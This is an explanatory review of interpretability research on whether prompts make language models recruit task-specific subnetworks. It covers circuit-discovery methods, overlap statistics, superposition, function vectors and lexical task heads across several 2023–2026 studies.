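# Whether pretrained language models recruit task-specific subnetworks from shared parts when prompted

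## What it means for a prompt to recruit part of a model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and these normally stay fixed afterward. Yet the same model will translate a sentence, add two numbers or name a capital city, depending on the prompt. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) starts from the puzzle that instructions or a few worked examples determine which task the model performs without changing its weights.

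A model's weights are the same whether a prompt makes it translate or add, so the difference between the two runs has to lie in the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way from prompt to answer. One popular idea is that the prompt selects a part of the network suited to the task. Here, a prompt recruits part of a model when it changes which units of the fixed model causally affect the output, or changes what those units do. A unit can be as small as a single neuron. A subnetwork is any subset of the weights, neurons, heads or connections that a researcher treats as one thing.

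### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which interpretability researchers mostly describe using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The last step turns the final sum into logits, one raw score for every token that could come next.

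Two kinds of layer take turns adding to the stream. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes how strongly to attend to that position and each earlier one, averages the vectors there in proportion to those strengths, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. In "France, whose capital," a head at the last position might attend to "France" and bring over what earlier layers have stored there about the country. The head's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, but its attention strengths depend on the vectors in the stream, so different prompts can make the same head attend to different words.

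The other kind of layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each position separately and holds thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that number.

The number of parts in a model depends on whether one counts blocks or neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five models of two to four billion parameters. They have between 234 and 1,188 components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

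In an ordinary dense transformer, all of these parts run on every prompt. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, since a router sends each token through only a few of the available MLP blocks. Even in a dense model, many neurons produce a value at or near zero on any given token and so add almost nothing. But a neuron with a large activation isn't necessarily important. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that certain outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times the size of others in their layer. A search for the neurons whose activations differ most between two kinds of text will tend to pick up these outliers whatever the texts are about.

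"Activated" is a misleading word for what a prompt does to a subnetwork. It is more useful to ask how much the answer would change if a unit's contribution were different.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

"The prompt recruits a task-specific subnetwork" can mean at least three things, and they lead to different expectations in an experiment.

On the most literal reading, the model has a separate subnetwork for each task. The units that matter for addition should then be mostly different from those that matter for translation, and damaging one set should leave the model able to do the other task. The model should also use the same set for nearly every addition problem. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience, where some researchers argue from contested brain-imaging evidence that certain regions respond to sentences but not to mathematics, music or code. Hanna and colleagues investigated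 whether language models develop a similar division without being designed to.

Another possibility is that the model has a shared set of parts, each with a fixed function, and that tasks differ in which parts they use and how those parts connect. For example, one attention head might always copy a name from earlier in the text, and any task that needs a name copied would depend on it. Related tasks should then have many parts in common, and removing a widely used part should hurt every task that uses it. The part should also have the same function in each of those tasks.

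A prompt might also change what parts do without changing which parts are used. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with prompts that state whether a tiny graph has arrows from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction asks whether the two-step path from A through B to C exists, and the other asks whether the direct arrow from A to C exists. The facts are identical, so only the task differs. Mohapatra and Bassett then slightly changed one attention head's output and measured the effect later in the network. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of their five models, the influence of an early head on one later head more than doubled when the instruction changed. If roles change like this, two tasks could use all the same components in different ways.

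Counting shared units cannot show whether those units do the same job in every task or different jobs in different tasks, since both predict high overlap. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) points out that a head reused by several tasks need not function the same way in each, and often produces a distinct output for each. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires measuring what a shared unit responds to and how its output affects later computation.

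More than one of these readings can hold in the same model at different scales. Each MLP block in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B has 8,192 neurons. Within one block, addition could depend on 500 neurons and translation on another 500, with no overlap. A study that counted neurons would correctly report separate subnetworks, while one that counted blocks would correctly report complete sharing. This difference in scale seems to explain much of the apparent disagreement between published studies.

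### Circuits, and how to find one

To test this, researchers need a way to establish which units matter. They usually study circuits, which are small subgraphs of the model that causal tests show to be responsible for a behaviour. The nodes of the full graph are the model's components. An edge runs from each component to every later one, because the residual stream is a sum and whatever one component adds can reach all later components. According to Hanna and colleagues, a circuit generally makes up no more than 5% of the model.

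In this line of work, a task is a set of paired prompts plus a score. Hanna and colleagues give the example of subject-verb agreement. The clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The score is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. It has to be continuous so that it can reflect partial damage. The most studied task of this kind is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

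Ablation removes a unit's contribution and measures how the model's performance changes. The result can depend on what replaces the unit's activation. Hanna and colleagues explain that zero is a poor replacement because activations are seldom zero in normal running, so setting one to zero can push the rest of the network into a state it never met in training. If accuracy then collapses, it is unclear whether the unit was important or the zero itself caused the damage. Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset is less disruptive but can still produce an unnatural state. The safest of the three substitutes is the value that the same unit takes on a different real input, such as the corrupted prompt. Results from zero ablation can still be sound. Li and Subramani zeroed units in their main experiments, repeated them with averages, and found that their conclusions held.

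Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher can run the clean prompt and overwrite one head's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the model now favours "is", that head carried the information about number. If the prediction doesn't change, either the head plays no part or it does the same thing on both prompts. The second possibility matters for recruitment because both prompts pose an agreement problem. A head that only registers that the task is agreement will have much the same output on each, so patching it will show nothing. A circuit found this way contains the parts that work out this particular answer, but it can miss the parts that set up the task.

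Patching is also slow, because each unit needs its own run of the model. Patching 350,208 neurons one at a time on 1,000 examples would take some 350 million runs. Attribution patching gets an estimate for every unit at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients (how fast the score changes as each number in the network changes). For a unit with activation z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, with m as the score,

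estimated effect = (z′ − z) · (gradient of m with respect to the unit's output).

If a neuron's activation would go from 2 to 5 and the score rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. This estimate assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate. If the score stops rising once the activation passes 3, the real effect is 0.4 and the estimate is three times too large. The common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points on the line between the corrupted input and the clean one. Hanna and colleagues note that these estimates still rank connections better than they measure the size of each effect. They are therefore good enough for choosing what belongs in a circuit, but much less reliable for comparing how much two tasks depend on the same unit.

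Other studies train a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations) or a mask (a learned on/off choice for each unit). Both methods still need the kind of causal checks described next.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task with everything outside it ablated. The usual measure is faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

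faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m(G) is the score of the full model, m(C) the score when only the circuit C runs normally, and m(∅) the score when the whole model runs on corrupted activations. Some invented numbers help. Say the score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and it stands at 4 for the full model and −4 for the fully corrupted one. A circuit that scores 2.8 has recovered 6.8 of the 8 points between them, for a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues used exactly that value as their threshold, taking for each task the smallest circuit that reached it.

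A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it performs the same as the corrupted baseline. The score can go above 1 when the circuit omits units that work against the right answer, and it falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the baseline.

The reverse test, for necessity, is to remove the circuit, keep everything else, and see whether the task fails. Removing any large piece of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They then divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy. If the intact model gets 90% right, and accuracy falls to 80% without the random set and to 35% without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5.

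The tests for necessity and sufficiency can give different results. If either of two heads can do the same job, removing one changes nothing, so neither looks necessary even though the task depends on the pair. Removing a few units can also ruin performance on a task without revealing which other parts are involved, which is why Hanna and colleagues require sufficiency as well.

Neither test shows that a circuit belongs to its task. An MLP block that does some basic processing on every word would pass a necessity test for addition, for translation and for anything else. Specificity asks how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's circuit. Here are two imaginary models, with the accuracy that each loses on addition:

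| Circuit removed | Points lost on addition, first model | Points lost on addition, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Addition's own circuit | 60 | 60 |
| Translation's circuit | 58 | 5 |
| Difference (specificity gap) | 2 | 55 |

Removing only the addition circuit would cause the same 60-point loss in both models. In the first model, however, translation's circuit is almost as important for addition as addition's own, so neither circuit should be called task-specific. In the second model, the label is accurate. With more than two tasks, Li and Subramani take the loss from removing a task's own circuit and subtract the average loss from removing each of the other tasks' circuits.

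The first model's gap of 2 points is consistent with several explanations. The two circuits might contain the same units, which might do one job in both tasks or a different job in each. The circuits might also contain different units that all serve general functions, so that removing either set severely impairs the model on every task. A large gap is more informative, at least against the idea of shared parts with changing jobs, because removing a part that both tasks rely on should hurt both, whatever the part does in each. But a large gap does not show that the circuits are disjoint, because two tasks can share half their units and still each depend on a few units of their own.

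### Overlap, and how much of it chance produces

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number of units in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index, J, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common. When two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their components, J = s/(2 − s), which is lower than s if the circuits partly overlap. For example, two circuits of 20 components with 12 in common share 60% of their components, but they have 28 distinct components between them, so J is 12/28, or about 0.43. Studies report both measures, so "60% shared" in one study can be the same result as an overlap of 0.43 in another.

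J also depends on the circuits' sizes. Hanna and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement held 0.71% of the model's edges on average, while their circuit for questions about coloured objects held 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, J would be only 0.71/3.00, or about 0.24.

Two circuits will also share some units by chance. If each is a random set containing a fraction k of all units, each member of the first has a probability k of being in the second. On average, the circuits therefore share a fraction k of their members, and the formula above gives a chance level of about k/(2 − k). This is about 0.5% at k = 1% and 5% at k = 10%. At k = 25%, roughly the average size of Hanna and colleagues' circuits when they counted whole components, it is 14%. An overlap of 14% is therefore what chance alone would produce between two large component circuits, but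 it would be strong evidence of sharing between two small edge circuits.

Small counts also add noise. Ten per cent of 234 components is about 23, and two random sets of 23 share between two and three members on average. Roughly one pair in twenty shares five or more, which gives a J of at least 12%. With 229,376 neurons, the J of two random tenths is almost always very close to 5%. Hanna and colleagues calculate the exact odds with the hypergeometric distribution, the formula for drawing without replacement.

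These calculations assume that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is doubtful. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. The model has 700 components, 28 of them MLP blocks. Two circuits of 70 components that always include all 28 blocks and otherwise pick their 42 heads at random would share about 31 components. That is an overlap of 28%, where the simple formula predicts 5%. A few blocks that every task needs can therefore be enough to produce a high overlap between circuits.

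### Superposition

The most common explanation for why unrelated tasks share units in a trained network is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is a city", that the network represents as a direction in its space of activations. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. But five directions spread evenly around a circle sit 72 degrees apart, and reading along one of them picks up only about 0.31 of whatever lies along its neighbour. If the five features rarely occur together, this interference seldom does any harm, and a small network trained on such data will represent more than two of them. If the features occur together all the time, the network represents only the two most important.

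Limited space in a language model favours sharing parts. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is 100 times its number of dimensions. Each attention head works in a smaller space still, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Li and Subramani note that the circuits for two tasks will share a head or MLP block if both tasks use it, even when they rely on different features within it. Ablating a shared head then damages both tasks.

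Researchers now disagree about how far superposition extends to single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate superposed features. Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. (A pole is a neuron's positive or negative range.) In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objects in IBTimes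 UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* that Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed to him.

Whether each neuron has one meaning or several matters little when the parts being compared are whole heads or MLP blocks. Even if every neuron in an MLP block had exactly one meaning, two tasks would share the block whenever each needed a few of its 8,192 neurons. Sharing at that level is almost guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the model performs the two tasks in a similar way.

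The dispute does matter for neurons, which may be shared across tasks without mixing unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt concerns the password cracker John the Ripper and when it concerns the Gospel writer John. The two topics have little to do with each other, but the neuron does the same simple job for both, and an overlap count would record it as shared between them.

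## How a prompt tells the model which task to do

The prompts "Translate to French: cat" and "Give the plural: cat" end in the same word, yet a model continues one with "chat" and the other with "cats". So the residual stream at the last position must contain some information about the task set by the earlier words. Researchers call this a task representation, meaning an activation pattern that indicates which task to do rather than what the answer is. If a prompt switches units on or changes their behaviour, the task representation is the most likely cause.

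Much of this research uses prompts that never name the task. A few-shot prompt lists solved examples and ends with an unsolved one, as in "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", and a capable model answers "Cairo". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt with no change to its weights. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so here it would be just "Egypt:", which leaves the task unclear.

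### Making a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. They called this representation a function vector. Their method has four steps, given here with the settings that Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* to match the original work.

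1. Run the model on 100 few-shot prompts for one task, all of which it answers correctly, and record the vector that each attention head adds to the residual stream at the last token. Average these vectors head by head. The individual countries largely wash out of the average, and whatever the prompts have in common remains.
2. Take 25 prompts and shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Japan might now sit beside Santiago. The words and the layout stay the same, but the examples no longer demonstrate a rule.
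3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts while overwriting one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer. Repeat for every head in the model.
4. Average each head's scores over all the tasks and keep the top 20 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

In symbols, if ā(t) is the average output of head a on task t,

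score(a) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, a set to ā(t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt),

function vector for t = sum of ā(t) over the top 20 heads.

If a shuffled prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 4% and overwriting one head raises it to 7%, that head scores 0.03. Most real scores are smaller. In Llama 3.2 3B, the selected heads averaged about 0.014, while the median head in the model scored less than one millionth.

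Shuffling the labels removes the task from the prompt, so this method can detect heads that only identify the task. Patching between two prompts for the same task misses these heads.

To test a function vector, a researcher adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. If the model now completes "Egypt:" with "Cairo", the vector has supplied the missing task. Todd and colleagues found that this works across many tasks and models, and in ordinary text unlike the original prompts. The effect is strongest in the middle layers. The vectors often contain information about which outputs are possible, such as city names, but that information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector. Adding two function vectors together also triggers, to some extent, a task that combines both.

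Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced a similar object, the task vector, in the same year. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, describe how the two differ. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one position, such as the arrow at the end of "small → big, fast →". Researchers replace the stream at the same position of a zero-shot prompt with the task vector, whereas they add a function vector to the existing stream. Task vectors are simpler to make, but they contain the contributions of every earlier component, so it is hard to tell which units produced the task signal. Function vectors are built from specific attention heads, which makes them more useful for studying recruitment.

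The standard recipe is good at finding heads that help with many tasks, but it cannot show that task-specific heads don't exist. Step 4 averages each head's score over about 50 tasks, so a head that matters a great deal for translation and for nothing else would score low and be dropped. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) likewise averages scores over 37 tasks. Because of this averaging, the fact that the recipe uses the same 20 heads for every task, with only their outputs differing, is weaker evidence than it seems that a prompt changes what shared parts do.

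*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) selected heads separately for each task and repeated the search at other positions in the prompt. The resulting function vectors mostly worked only when taken from the colons that come right before an answer. The transferable signal therefore seems to form where the model has to produce an answer, rather than being present in the residual stream throughout the prompt. The same procedure did not yield working function vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models.

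### How several examples combine

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how the examples inside a single prompt work together, which a function vector averaged over 100 prompts cannot show. For each example, they blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only that example and the query, then recorded the summed output of the function-vector heads. They then tried to rebuild the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum of these per-example vectors, with one weight for each example's position in the prompt and the same weights across a batch of prompts.

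In Gemma 2 2B, the rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones (1 would mean the same direction) and accounted for at least 87.5% of their variance. Adding the rebuilt vectors to zero-shot prompts produced most of the accuracy that the real vectors did. At this stage the examples' contributions add together, and no single example has to dominate.

When some examples are ambiguous, the heads give more weight to the unambiguous ones. "Put: put", for instance, fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word". Wang and colleagues built past-tense prompts of ten examples, only three of which were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the heads' attention to the examples, but only 32%, about an even share, when the researchers prevented the examples from attending to one another.

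A head could produce a better function vector by attending to better examples or by copying better information from them. These can be tested separately because a head's attention strengths come from comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one, while the content it copies comes from a third vector, the value. Wang and colleagues combined the queries and keys from a run with normal attention between examples with the values from a run without it, and then did the reverse. Most of the consistent improvement came from the queries and keys. Because the set of heads was fixed by design, this is fairly direct evidence that a prompt changes what those heads do mainly by redirecting their attention.

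### What the vectors leave out

Most tasks in this literature are one-word mappings such as antonyms and capitals. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested harder tasks, including finding the negation word in a sentence and finding its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". They kept only the test sentences that a model got right when given ten examples, so a perfect vector would score 100%. On finding the negation word, the vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J-6B and 80% in Qwen3-4B. On scope, they reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

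The models could do the scope task when given the examples, so the examples must have supplied something the vectors missed. The vectors may have failed partly because the answers are several words long. A model may still represent a task when its function vector fails, and a function vector that works may reproduce only part of the prompt's effect.

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) measures how much is lost when a task vector replaces the examples in a prompt. It compares a model's probabilities for each possible label when the model has 30 examples with its probabilities when it has only a vector made from them. Across four text-classification benchmarks and two models, a smaller gap went with higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6. The paper's method, which computes a new vector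 for each query, beat earlier task-vector methods by 9.2% on average. If the best vector depends on the query, a single fixed vector per task can only approximate what the examples do.

### Instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads

A user can also state the task, as in "Map a country to its capital city." If a task had its own subnetwork, one would expect both instructions and examples to recruit it. Davidson and colleagues tested this on 12 models and about 50 simple tasks. They had a larger model write instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. The rest of the method stayed the same, except that they replaced the shuffled labels with uninformative text of about the same length and probability: strings of unrelated tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for a different task.

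Instructions yielded working function vectors. In the best models, adding one to a zero-shot prompt raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 8% on these tasks with no instruction and 85% with one of the five best instructions, so the vectors recover a good part, but far from all, of an instruction's effect. They worked poorly in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the standard layer for adding them seems to have been a bad choice.

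But the heads were mostly different. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B (a Jaccard index of 0.21) and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.11). Llama 3.2 3B has 672 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average. The overlap is well above chance, even allowing for important heads clustering in certain layers. Davidson and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as partly overlapping, which seems right.

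Adding both vectors at once generally gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, as one would expect if they carried different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger push in roughly the same direction.

Davidson and colleagues also made hybrid vectors by taking the heads found with one kind of prompt and summing those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Vectors that combined instruction heads with example activations mostly lost less accuracy than vectors that combined example heads with instruction activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, heads found with instructions also scored higher on example prompts (0.0029) than heads found with examples scored on instruction prompts (0.0018). Davidson and colleagues conclude that inferring a task from instructions relies on heads that play a minor role in inferring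 it from examples, and that the heads specialized for examples are less useful for instructions.

The asymmetry is the weakest of Davidson and colleagues' findings. Top heads score much higher on example prompts in general, so the raw scores are hard to compare. On example prompts, the example heads scored 0.0139 and the instruction heads scored 21% of that. On instruction prompts, the instruction heads scored 0.0036 and the example heads scored 50% of that. Relative to the scores of the heads that match the prompt type, the asymmetry reverses in all four of the main models, though only narrowly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (25% against 28%). Davidson and colleagues point out that the median head scores higher on instruction prompts, but the comparison concerns the top heads, which score higher on example prompts. The hybrid vectors don't settle the question because they swap heads and activations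 together, so the better result could come from a stronger signal in the example activations rather than from the choice of heads.

They also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained models, which have been taught to follow instructions. Instruction vectors worked much better in the post-trained models, but the number of heads shared between instructions and examples was the same in both. In three base models, adding the instruction vector from the post-trained version raised accuracy almost to the level the vector reached in the post-trained model. In the Llama 3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where the added vector works, the base model can evidently already use it, so post-training seems to have improved the earlier step of turning an instruction into a vector.

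### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a different kind of head and reached a different answer about shared heads. They used the logit lens, which treats one component's output as if it were the final residual stream and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For some heads, which they call lexical task heads, the top-scoring tokens describe the task. Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decodes to "cities" and "towns" on "The capital city of Japan is", and another head decodes to "opposite" and "reverse" on "The antonym of push is".

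The study covered 17 simple tasks in 13 models, though most of its detailed results come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each task, it collected one set of lexical task heads from instruction prompts and another from example prompts, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of the heads were in both sets. If the sets are the same size, that corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.57. Related tasks, such as different kinds of factual lookup, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

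A head's output can decode to the right word without affecting the model's answer, so the researchers also tested the lexical heads by patching. They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, multiplied the average by a scaling factor, and wrote it into a zero-shot prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from example prompts and from several wordings of an instruction had similar effects. The patch recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect when the task was to name its capital, even though the two tasks share some heads. The heads' outputs therefore carry task information that the identity of the heads alone does not.

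Yang and colleagues treat the wide range, from 10% to 90%, as a sign that lexical heads are only part of the mechanism. They may also have missed heads that represent a task in a form that doesn't translate into words. Scaling a head's output to several times its usual strength may also make it do things that it doesn't do when the model runs normally.

The 73% figure depends on the definition of a lexical task head. A head qualifies for a single prompt if at least one of its top ten decoded tokens is on a prepared list of words for the task. To qualify for a style of prompt, it needs to do this on only 10% of the prompts.

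A head that produced random words would almost never pass this test, lenient as it sounds, because the list has at most a few dozen entries and the vocabulary has more than 100,000. The more serious worry is that heads pass for the wrong reason. An instruction that contains the words "capital city" could lead a head to repeat "city" without any general representation of the task. This error would lower the overlap, since the example prompts contain no such word to repeat. Other errors would raise it. For example, when the task is to name the country where a park is located, some of the listed heads decode to "National", and "National Park" appears in prompts of both styles.

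To check the criterion, Yang and colleagues had three commercial models write the word lists, and found comparable heads. They also varied the thresholds. The number of heads necessarily fell as the criteria became stricter, but that doesn't establish whether the overlap would stay near 73%. The patching results are better support for shared heads because they don't depend on the decoded words.

### Why both findings can hold

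Davidson and colleagues found 20% to 35% of heads in common, and Yang and colleagues found 73%. The two studies used similar tasks and overlapping models, but they counted different things.

| | Davidson and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies a head | Its average output raises the probability of the right answer on an uninformative prompt | Its output decodes to a word for the task |
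| Number of heads | Always 20 | As many as pass the threshold |
| Scope of the selection | All tasks together | Each task separately |
| Heads common to instructions and examples | 7 of 20 in Llama 3.2 3B, 4 of 20 in Llama 3.1 8B | 73% on average in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |

Yang and colleagues compared the lexical task heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the top 20 function-vector heads and found that the two sets were largely separate. One set can therefore differ between prompt styles while the other stays much the same.

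The fixed cutoff of 20 may also make the overlap in function-vector heads look smaller than it is. Effects are more spread out with instructions. In the four main models, the top 20 heads for examples had average scores 2.2 to 4.8 times those of the top 20 for instructions. When many heads have similar scores, a head that helps in both settings can easily rank 18th in one and 25th in the other, and so not count as shared. However, the top heads for instructions changed little when Davidson and colleagues varied the length of the instructions and the uninformative text.

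Mostly separate sets of heads can also convey the same task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects function-vector heads by how far their average output on a task's prompts departs from what one would expect from their behaviour on ordinary text. For a language task, only 2 of the 10 heads it selected were also among the causal method's 10. Yet the summed outputs of its heads scored 0.40 when transferred to new prompts, against 0.27 for the causal method's heads. An overlap of 4 in 20 between instructions and examples is therefore weak evidence that the model handles them in fundamentally different ways.

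Instructions and examples plausibly need different heads to identify the task, because an instruction states the task and examples only imply it. A common set of heads may then describe the task in similar terms for both kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues also expect the identification step to differ. The order, with separate identification followed by a shared description, is still a conjecture. Testing it would require intervening on the function-vector heads and measuring how the lexical heads respond.

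### Weak signals and competing tasks

Prompts for the same task may reach largely the same lexical heads, yet their accuracy can differ by a factor of four, as it does for antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues argue that much of the difference comes from how strongly a prompt activates those heads.

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer. Both the number of active heads and the length of their outputs also increased with the number of examples in the prompt. In 14 of the 17 tasks, one or the other rose with accuracy. These are correlations, so the researchers also took prompts that had failed and replaced the lexical heads' outputs with a scaled-up average from successful prompts. This corrected some of the failures.

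The repair seems to work through another group of heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads because their outputs decode to the answer. For "Japan", these heads can bring up "Tokyo", "Japanese", "kimonos" and many other associations. When the researchers strengthened the lexical heads' output, more retrieval heads decoded to the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. On this account, the lexical heads narrow down the associations, and when their signal is too weak, the model can give an associated word instead of the answer. For example, when asked who makes the Bluesmobile, the Dodge car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gives the name of the film.

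A prompt can also activate the wrong task. When the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" are followed by "Bluesmobile:", the model answers "America". The intended task is to name the producer, but North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. Such ambiguous prompts activated the producer heads less and the country heads more than clearer prompts did.

The same happened in a task with lists of numbers. When the examples made it clear that the rule was to pick the even number, the model was right 94% of the time. When every example also fitted the rule "pick the first number", it was right 0% of the time. That score somewhat overstates the model's failure, since the examples supported both rules equally well and the model followed the one the researchers hadn't intended. The result is still useful evidence about recruitment, because the active heads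 changed with the rule the model inferred from the examples, even though the wording of the query stayed the same.

The signal can also be too strong. In a test on 164 programming problems, Yang and colleagues found heads that decode to "Python" or "JavaScript". Head 13 in layer 9 belongs to both groups and decodes to whichever language the prompt calls for. A small boost to the Python heads had no effect on a JavaScript prompt. A moderate boost made the model write Python 90% of the time, and too large a boost made it repeat the word "Python". The signal for a task can therefore vary in strength, which a description of units as simply on or off leaves out.

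### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

The tasks discussed so far appear many times in a model's training data. A prompt can also demonstrate a rule that never appeared there. In that case, it is less clear that the prompt recruits something already in the network, because the network may contain nothing specific to the task.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied the difference in small transformers that they trained from scratch. In the simplest experiment, each training sequence is a series of rolls of one loaded die, and the model has to predict the next roll without being told which die it is. Each die is a separate task. With three dice in training, the model's middle layers developed three task vectors, one for each die. Early in a sequence, the hidden state lay between the three vectors. As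 more rolls came in, it moved toward the vector for the correct die, and its weights on the three vectors closely tracked the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for each die. When the researchers replaced these weights with a random mixture, the model's predictions moved toward that mixture. The model is using the context to select among tasks it has stored, which is retrieval.

Retrieval cannot predict most new dice well, because no mixture of the three stored dice matches them. A model can instead count the rolls in the context and predict from the counts, which works for any die. To see when models learn to do this, Yan and colleagues gave three common tasks 90% of the training sequences and divided the other 10% among a growing number of rare tasks. The model relied on retrieval even for new tasks when there were few rare tasks, but shifted toward learning from the context when there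 were many. The shift appears to come from having less data for each rare task, because it disappeared when they kept that amount constant.

Both modes can exist in one trained model, in nearly perpendicular parts of its activation space. Yan and colleagues showed this by deleting each part in turn and measuring how much of the benefit of context was lost. In the dice experiment, removing the task-vector directions erased 211% of the benefit on common tasks (the model did worse than with no context) and 12% on new ones. Removing a set of directions outside them erased 4% on common tasks and 96% on new ones. Removing the same number of random directions erased about 3% on new tasks. The results for linear regression and for sequences with simple transition rules followed the same pattern.

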